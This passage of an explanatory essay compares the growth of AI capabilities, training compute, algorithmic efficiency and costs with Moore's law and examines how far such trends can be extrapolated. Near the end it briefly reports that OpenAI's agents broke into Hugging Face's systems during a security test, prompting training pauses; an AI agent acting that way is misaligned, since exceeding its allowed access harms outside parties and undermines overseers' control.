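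Kwa and colleagues at METR rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but their success rates improved at a similar pace on both. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. However, even the messier tasks could be scored automatically, so the comparison leaves out the work critics care about most. METR has since found that results look much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it.

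Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the growth itself is slower on real work. He writes that the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that AI could handle with 80% success grew dramatically more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is evidence about the growth rate, which METR's comparison of clean and messy tasks can't settle. Exponential growth is thus well supported for software tasks of up to about 16 hours that a program can check. METR reports similar trends for other kinds of work in several fields, with very different time horizons, but nobody has a comparably long data series for work that depends on judgement.

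### The price of a fixed level

AI progress can also be measured in dollars, a more familiar unit, by tracking the lowest price at which any model reaches a given benchmark score. Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that this price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so it halves every 3.6 to 5.2 months. Altman's tenfold fall is at the top of that range.

Running benchmarks on the best models has become more expensive even as the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen. In an invented example, the first model to reach a certain score costs $100 to run through the test. A year later, a smaller model reaches the same score for $15, while the new best model scores higher and costs $300. Someone who needs only the old score now pays 85% less, while someone who always wants the best model pays three times as much. A chart of only one of these prices would mislead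 the other buyer. A price series for a fixed score also has any weaknesses of the test itself, and it ends once nobody offers a model that scores that low.

METR has also proposed measuring ability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The model is cheaper than people below that budget and more expensive above it.

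METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods produced an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then had six AI models try to speed up an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

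Dollars are easier to compare than task-hours, but METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain because most of the volunteers' time went into ideas that failed. Only two models are clearly above zero, so it is also too early to compute a doubling time.

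## Are the causes of AI growth like the causes of chip growth?

Moore divided sixteen doublings of chip complexity among larger chips, finer lines and cleverer design, so he could see which of the three was about to run out. AI growth can be divided similarly. Training compute depends on the price-performance of chips, on spending and on the length of training runs. Algorithmic efficiency determines how much ability a developer gets from that compute.

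### Where a fivefold increase comes from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing one by the other gives

5 / 1.49 = 3.4

so developers must have paid for about 3.4 times as much chip time each year, by using more chips or by running them for longer. The dashboard's separate estimate for the cost of training, 3.5-fold growth a year, agrees well with this.

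It is less clear how much of the 3.4 comes from longer runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* says that runs get 1.4 times longer each year and that this explains about a third of the growth in compute. These figures don't match, because runs would have to get about 1.7 times longer each year to account for a third of the doublings. Epoch AI has also measured the growth in run length directly for models since 2018 and found that it was 1.53-fold a year, which is the figure in the table.

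| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | 1.49-fold | 0.58 | 25% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 0.61 | 26% |
| More money for chips at any one time (the remainder) | 2.2-fold | 1.13 | 49% |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 2.32 | 100% |

These shares are approximate because the series cover different periods and the growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 4-fold to 6-fold a year for training compute and 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold a year for price-performance, so better chips could account for 17% to 37% of the doublings. Price-performance also grew unevenly, rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the data cover just three years, that one generation of chips largely determines the average.

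Part of what developers pay for chips is Nvidia's profit. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but this compares Google's cost of obtaining its own chips with the price Nvidia charges. A developer can save a lot by switching to chips it designs itself, but it can make that switch only once.

Moore's law gave buyers more transistors for the same money. In AI, about three quarters of the doublings in training compute came from paying for more chip time. Chip makers also had to spend more, but their spending rose much more gradually. Under Rock's law, the cost of a factory grows almost 6-fold in a decade. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That is slower than the dashboard's 3.5-fold, but at that rate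 the cost would still grow about 6,300-fold in a decade.

### How training compute left Moore's law behind

The compute used to train AI once grew about as fast as chips improved. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 well-known AI systems and found that it doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010. Only 19 of the systems date from that period, but the result makes sense because researchers whose budgets stay the same can increase their compute only as fast as chips improve.

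That changed when researchers began using graphics processors to train neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold between the image-recognition program AlexNet and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI attributed this mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, while large results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100.

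OpenAI thought that the compute used in the largest AI training runs could keep doubling every 3.4 months for several more years. Sevilla and colleagues cite a later analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If the doubling had continued at that rate, GPT-3 would have used about 500 times as much.

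| Source | Systems and period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | All, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months |
| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues attribute the mismatch to OpenAI's small sample of 15 systems and to a group of giant models that large companies began training in late 2015. These started at 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary systems. A line that begins among the ordinary systems and ends among the giants is steeper than the trend in either group. The jump resembles the surge in internet traffic of 1995–96, when a one-time change looked like sustained growth. But Sevilla and colleagues chose which models counted as giants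 by intuition, and they are not confident that the giants form a separate group.

The slower rate has held up much better. Epoch AI found that compute grew 4-fold to 5-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, close to the current rate of 5-fold. But developers have published little about the compute used for their newest models, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

### Can the money keep growing?

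Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, which was 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of this has nothing to do with AI. If it kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach

- 725 × 1.77³, or about $4 trillion, in 2029;
- 725 × 1.77⁵, or about $12.6 trillion, in 2031.

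World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year and grows by a few per cent annually. The four companies' spending would therefore rise from under 1% of world output to 3 or 4% in 2029 and around a tenth in 2031. The 2029 share is conceivable if AI earns enough, but spending growth will almost certainly slow before the share reaches a tenth. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips alone grew by 63%, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025.

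Physical supply may slow growth earlier. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute of a leading training run grows 5-fold, so the share of the world's chip time that these runs use doubles about every year. There is some room for this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. But a 10% share can double only 3.3 times before it reaches 100%.

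The length of training runs is also limited. Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. Chips and methods improve during a run, so a rival who starts later can overtake it. If run length started at 100 days and grew by a factor of 1.4 each year, it would reach a year in under four years.

Data centres are also growing more slowly than training compute. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months, while training compute would grow 6.5-fold at its current pace. Developers can make up some of the difference by training one model at several sites, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

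The largest data centres already approach a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, and one that size takes about two years to build. If chips performed 31% more computations per joule each year, the later pace of Koomey's law, each quarter's new AI chips would still need 1.9 times as much power as those of a year earlier. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and memory has become scarce and expensive. Even so, Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030.

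### Getting more from the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency triples if matching the performance of a model that needed 100 units of training compute last year takes only 33 this year. Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the performance, compute and release dates of many models, and their estimates differ greatly.

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares estimates, including two from papers he co-wrote in 2024 and 2025. One of the highest is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.

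| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly the main stage of training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho, 2026 | Best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Models catching up with earlier ones, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 for the coming year |

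Growth of 3-fold a year compounds to 27-fold over three years, while 60-fold a year compounds to 216,000-fold. Some of the difference between these rates is noise. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, a similar model, and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, the compute needed for a similar model would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

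The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly compute requirements fall for matching a level that some model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's output (distillation). DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. Catch-up figures are therefore weak evidence of how quickly compute requirements fall for reaching a new level.

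Another problem is that the value of an improvement can depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold because they partly overlapped.

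Two changes mattered far more in large training runs than in small ones. One was the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Measured in doublings, the two changes together account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

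Efficiency can seem to improve even when nobody invents anything. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one doubles each time training compute grows tenfold. If compute grows 5-fold a year, that advantage grows 1.6-fold a year, although the new method stays the same. Some of the growth that researchers credit to better methods would then depend on spending, and would stop if budgets stopped growing.

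Gundlach and colleagues based this argument on experiments with very small models, which had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They extrapolated the results to training runs about 100,000 times larger than their largest. They also did not test improvements in training data, which Ho thinks explain much of the recent progress. He points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. That is hard to explain if larger runs are the main source of the gains.

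Efficiency can also be measured by price. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that attributed the fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score to yearly gains of 1.3-fold from hardware and about 3-fold from better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that estimate that the necessary resources halve every 6 to 8 months. One studied training compute, another the price of using models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei. Agreement among such different quantities is only weak evidence for the 3-fold figure.

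The next table multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get what researchers call effective compute. It treats the factors as independent, although they may not be.

| Factor | Share of doublings if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Share if it grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | 15% | 10% |
| Spending and longer runs | 45% | 31% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 41% | 59% |
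| Effective compute | 15-fold a year | 50-fold a year |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a lower total of about 10-fold a year, from 1.5-fold for hardware, 2.5-fold for investment and 3-fold for algorithms. Hardware accounts for 17% of the doublings in this version. Better chips contribute only a small part of AI's growth in all three versions.

But AI would not need growing budgets to outpace Moore's law. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) considers a developer with a fixed yearly budget, whose total compute would grow only linearly if efficiency never improved. If chips improved 1.49-fold a year and methods 3-fold, each year's budget would buy 4.5 times as much effective compute as the previous year's. Even if methods improved only 1.5-fold, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as an estimate for small models, the gain would be 2.2-fold. Progress would slow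 sharply from its current rate but still exceed Moore's later pace of 1.41-fold a year.

### The "densing law"

Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest have proposed a closer counterpart to Moore's law. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

effective number of parameters / actual number of parameters

where the effective number is how many parameters a standard reference model would need for the same benchmark results. If a model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3. Xiao and colleagues examined 29 openly available models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. In one case, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched or beat one with 7 billion from about four months earlier.

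Fewer parameters make a model cheaper to run but not necessarily cheaper to train. The calculation assumes the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens. A small model trained on ten times as much text can have a high density because its developer spent more on training it. Density also depends on the choice of benchmarks.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 openly available models on factual knowledge instead. If the densing law applied, models of a given size would have improved by about 15 percentage points a year. The actual improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. Smaller models have become better at reasoning but hardly better at storing facts, much as TSMC kept shrinking logic circuits while its on-chip memory stayed the same size. The densing law therefore describes a trend in only some abilities.

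### Does AI speed up its own progress?

Engineers design chips with computers, since nobody could place and check billions of transistors by hand. Each generation of chips therefore helped them design the next. But keeping the doubling time steady still took more and more researchers, so this help was not enough to sustain progress by itself. AI could differ if models do a large enough part of the research.

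Developers' own figures suggest that this part is growing. Cunningham and colleagues report several from 2026:

- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for running AI models on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Anthropic said that the amount of code its engineers merged per day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
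- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by models, Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also reports some evidence from outside the companies. In a study of contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, the share of working days on which contributors merged code representing very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

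To find out whether such gains could sustain an acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which research makes algorithms more efficient, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models contribute more research. Without any growth in staff or chips, progress accelerates only if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which efficiency rises for each 1% of extra research effort. It is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs both grew roughly 3-fold a year. The second number, c, measures how much a model's score on Epoch's capability index rises with efficiency. It is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. The last number, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. Given these values of r and c, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

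Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Even if productivity did rise fourfold over those 16 points, that is a rise of 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). At that rate, an efficiency gain of 10% leads to a further gain of about 6%, then 3%, and so on, with the gains shrinking until the total is a little over 20%. If productivity rose by more than 15% per point, each gain would be larger than the one before.

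AI is plausibly below the threshold, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, r becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research inputs are now growing faster than 3-fold a year, which would raise the threshold. The true gain in productivity is also probably below 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep increasing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

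*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows, in a mathematical model, that rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop and that such a loop can begin before any acceleration is visible, so a speed-up alone would not establish that one had begun. AI research still depends on growing inputs, as chip research did. Staff numbers at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 7% a year for research effort on chips.

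### A roadmap to keep the pace, and calls to slow it

The chip industry's shared roadmap helped its members bring out new transistors on time. In 2026, AI developers began to discuss coordinating to slow progress instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the pace needed managing. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

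By then some developers had paused part of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run of that kind, which began on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in late September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

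Short pauses hardly affect a trend this steep. If training compute doubles every 5.2 months, a two-week delay leaves it about 6% below the trend, a gap too small to see on a logarithmic chart. If every developer paused for a year, training compute would be a fifth of what it would otherwise have been.

Such a pause would also be harder to organise than the chip industry's roadmap was. Chip firms had their own reasons to keep to the timetable, but an AI developer that slows down while its rivals continue may lose customers to them. Unlike the roadmap, an agreement to slow down therefore needs a way to check that everyone complies.

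## How far can an exponential trend be extrapolated?

AI can stay on its current path only if spending keeps growing and chips and methods keep improving. Forecasting each of these separately is hard, so most people extend the overall trend instead. Researchers have tested how well this works for older technologies by hindcasting, which means using data up to some past year to forecast later years, then comparing the forecasts with what happened.

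### Six rules and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. The data for each technology covered 10 to 39 years of production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. In this test, "Moore's law" means that unit cost falls by the same percentage every year, while Wright's law means that it falls as cumulative production grows.

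Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules, so the choice of rule mattered little.

The two laws did almost equally well because the production of nearly every technology grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(g × t) and cost falls as e^(−a × t), then t equals ln x / g, and

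cost = x^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. A forecaster who gets the same answer from both has therefore learned little from the second. The tests also say little about what happens when production falls, because that rarely happened in the data. For AI, a fall in spending is an important case, since about three quarters of the doublings in training compute came from paying for more chip time.

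One of the six rules, by Nordhaus, combined Moore's law with Wright's. It fit past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They saw this mismatch as a sign of overfitting. A rule with more adjustable parameters can fit random variation in past data more closely, but that variation doesn't repeat.

### How the error grows

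Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of such a forecast should be. They treat cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock. After a bad year, cost continues from its new level rather than returning to its old trend line. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value of y plus τ times its average yearly change over the last m years.

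Such a forecast goes wrong because new shocks add up, and because an average over m noisy years gives a slightly wrong slope. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope. The table gives the square root of the bracketed expression, which is the typical forecast error as a multiple of one year's noise.

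| Years ahead | Record of 7 years | Record of 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 14 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

When a forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back, new shocks and error in the estimated slope contribute equally to the forecast error. Further ahead, the slope error contributes more.

Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, and Kryder's disk forecast failed in the same direction.

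For transistors, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.50 a year with noise of 0.24. The formula implies that a ten-year forecast would typically miss by a factor of 3.3 if it were based on seven years of data, and by a factor of 2.4 if it were based on 38. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises these factors to nearly 5 and about 3. Even the forecast from seven years of data would be useful, because a decline of 0.50 a year cuts the cost about 150-fold in ten years.

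But transistors improved unusually steadily. Noise generally rises with the speed of improvement, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line predicts noise of 0.40 for a technology improving as fast as transistors did. For DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.84 a year with noise of 0.83. With that much noise, a ten-year forecast from seven years of data would typically be off by a factor of 60, even if good and bad years did not come in runs. The smoothness of Moore's law is therefore a poor guide to how closely another fast-improving technology will follow its trend.

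These tests may also make extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster working at the time could not have known which to leave out.

### Seven years of AI data

METR's chart of time horizons begins with GPT-2 in 2019, so the record is a little over seven years long. Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on costs, not on measures of ability, so at most its general pattern applies to time horizons. If it does, the uncertainty in a forecast for 2028 comes mainly from new shocks between now and then, and a longer record would help little. In a forecast for the mid-2030s, uncertainty about the trend's slope contributes about as much to the squared error as new shocks do. In a forecast for 2050,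 uncertainty about the slope contributes more than three quarters of the squared error.

This assumes that the underlying slope has stayed the same since 2019. When Korenblit refitted METR's data with two straight lines instead of one, the break came in early 2024, with faster growth afterwards. The two versions fit almost equally well, and he only slightly favours the one with the break. If the break is real, the current pace has lasted less than three years so far, and doubt about the slope would be the main source of uncertainty in any forecast beyond about 2029.

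### Why early data hide the ceiling

A random walk with drift has no ceiling. Many critics of AI forecasts expect a logistic curve instead, and they are right that it can look exponential for a long time. Dividing the logistic curve y by the exponential that it follows at the outset gives

y / exponential = 1 − y/L

where L is the ceiling. The curve falls below its exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling that it has reached.

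| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | The same in doublings | Growth still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 100-fold |
| 10% | 10% | 0.15 | 10-fold |
| 25% | 25% | 0.4 | 4-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 2-fold |
| 75% | 75% | 2 | 1.3-fold |

When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below its early exponential trend and can still grow tenfold. By the time it has fallen to half that trend, it can double only once more.

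METR could not detect a single model falling 10% short of the exponential trend, and might miss a shortfall of a factor of two. *How to game the METR plot* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If this model were at half the ceiling, the exponential trend would give 9 hours and 38 minutes, which is well inside the interval. Measuring many models helps only partly, because they all attempt the same tasks and so share some of the same errors. The trend is also an estimate, so when recent models fall short of it, refitting it flattens the line slightly and removes part of the apparent shortfall.

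*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's newer data, and all four matched it about equally well. The table shows when each curve would bring the 50% horizon to one month and to 125 years of human work.

| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
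| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates are averages, with large uncertainty around each. For the exponential, the 95% range for 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033, and the author warns that the ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. METR objected that the alternative curves would probably not fit the models of 2019 to 2023 well. The author then added those models, and the curves' scores for fit still differed very little. The author also tried a fifth curve, which becomes infinite on a certain date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from what the author had assumed beforehand.

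The three growing curves reach a one-month horizon within ten months of one another, but they reach a 125-year horizon two and a half years apart. The choice between them therefore matters much less for the next two years than for the next ten. The curve that levels off, however, diverges from the others almost at once.

### Did METR's curve pass its midpoint in June 2025?

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the levelling-off might already have begun. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to METR's results for the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered a logistic curve, but reported that its steepest point would lie far in the future.

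Their sigmoid matched the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But this comparison favours the sigmoid, because they fitted it by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes by 10% is an error of 14 minutes, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 100 is an error of only about three minutes. A curve can therefore fit the early years very badly and still have a low mean squared error.

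Fitting the original values can also produce the opposite conclusion. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* found that a curve rising to infinity in finite time fits METR's data, but a reader objected that its code had also fitted the original values. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in different ways isn't fair.

They also propose a model with two parts. One is the ability of the basic language model. The other is reasoning, which developers add by training a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The model has the form

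horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid over time, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The fit puts the steepest point of the base curve at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. On this account, basic models were running out of easy gains when reasoning arrived and kept the total rising. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

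Ge and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their models. They judged every curve on the same data used to fit it, and their two-part model has more adjustable parameters than METR's line. Nordhaus's rule also fitted past data well, but it forecast badly. Ge and colleagues had no independent evidence that base ability and reasoning multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their own account as an alternative, not a refutation. The later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, keeps the main claim and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

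The paper does not give the ceiling of the simple sigmoid, but it can be estimated because a logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. On METR's older tasks, the best model of April 2025, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about an hour and a half, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August. The curve's value at its steepest point, in June, should lie between these, which puts the ceiling between about 3 and 4.5 hours.

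Opus 4.5 was already slightly above that. METR had measured it before the paper appeared, but the paper's 15 models do not include it. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 covers the whole range of possible ceilings, so this result alone proves little. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours. By then METR had switched to a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by about a third. If the ceiling rises by the same proportion, it would be between 4 and 6 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is then at least twice the ceiling, though the bottom of its interval still falls within that range.

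The simple sigmoid therefore failed as a forecast within weeks, unless METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is far too high. The two-part model also did badly. It agreed closely with METR's original trend at that time, which gives about 4 hours for February 2026 when extended from GPT-5, or 5.5 on the newer tasks. Growth was faster than both the sceptics' curve and the exponential they were criticising.

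It is harder to check whether reasoning passed its steepest point in June 2026. METR's chart is unreliable above 16 hours, so a slowdown that began in that range would be hard to see in it. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI would fit such a slowdown, but they cover only four months.

### New methods on top of old ones

The two-part model is a small version of Denning and Lewis's account of chips, in which new methods keep replacing exhausted ones. Ge and colleagues model what happens when the replacements stop by multiplying k sigmoids whose steepest points are evenly spaced in time. They prove that while all the sigmoids are far below their ceilings, the product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single one. Each time a sigmoid levels off, the growth rate falls by that sigmoid's share, and the product levels off after the last one does.

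Suppose three methods each double the total every year until they run out. Together they give eightfold growth a year, then fourfold once the first is exhausted, then twofold, then none. On a logarithmic chart, the line becomes less steep each time a method runs out. The line stays straight only if a new method starts working whenever an old one stops. A long straight line is therefore evidence that new methods have so far replaced old ones in time.

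AI capabilities have probably improved faster since 2024, as one would expect if a strong new method arrived before the older ones stopped yielding gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to, a better test than the one Ge and colleagues used. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and reasoning models seem to be the cause. Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues thus largely agree about what drove recent growth, but their evidence doesn't settle whether anything comparable will follow.

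To judge whether a trend will continue, forecasters can examine the methods already in use, for instance by checking whether larger training runs still bring the expected gains, or how much more power and memory the next ones will need. They cannot measure an invention that does not exist yet, and experts do not seem good at spotting such inventions early. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looked back at the breakthrough technologies that MIT Technology Review had selected, and judged the forecasts poor. It suggests watching components that already improve rapidly, such as computer chips, since they often make new products affordable.

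There is a theoretical reason to expect new methods to keep coming. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) simulates inventors who combine existing ideas into new ones. Performance improves exponentially because every new idea adds to the stock that can be combined. The simulation also reproduces the finding that technologies that improve faster have noisier trends. However, it implies that effort has little influence on the pace of improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the chip industry's need for 18 times as many researchers to achieve the same growth. Ideas remain easy to find in the simulation, but if each one takes more research than the last, the supply of new methods depends on growing budgets.

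The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* says that current growth could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, or that AI could equally reach the natural limits of today's methods by then. The report predicts that obstacles will eventually turn even self-accelerating growth into an S-curve, but says the point at which they would take effect is unknown.

### Guessing how long a trend will last

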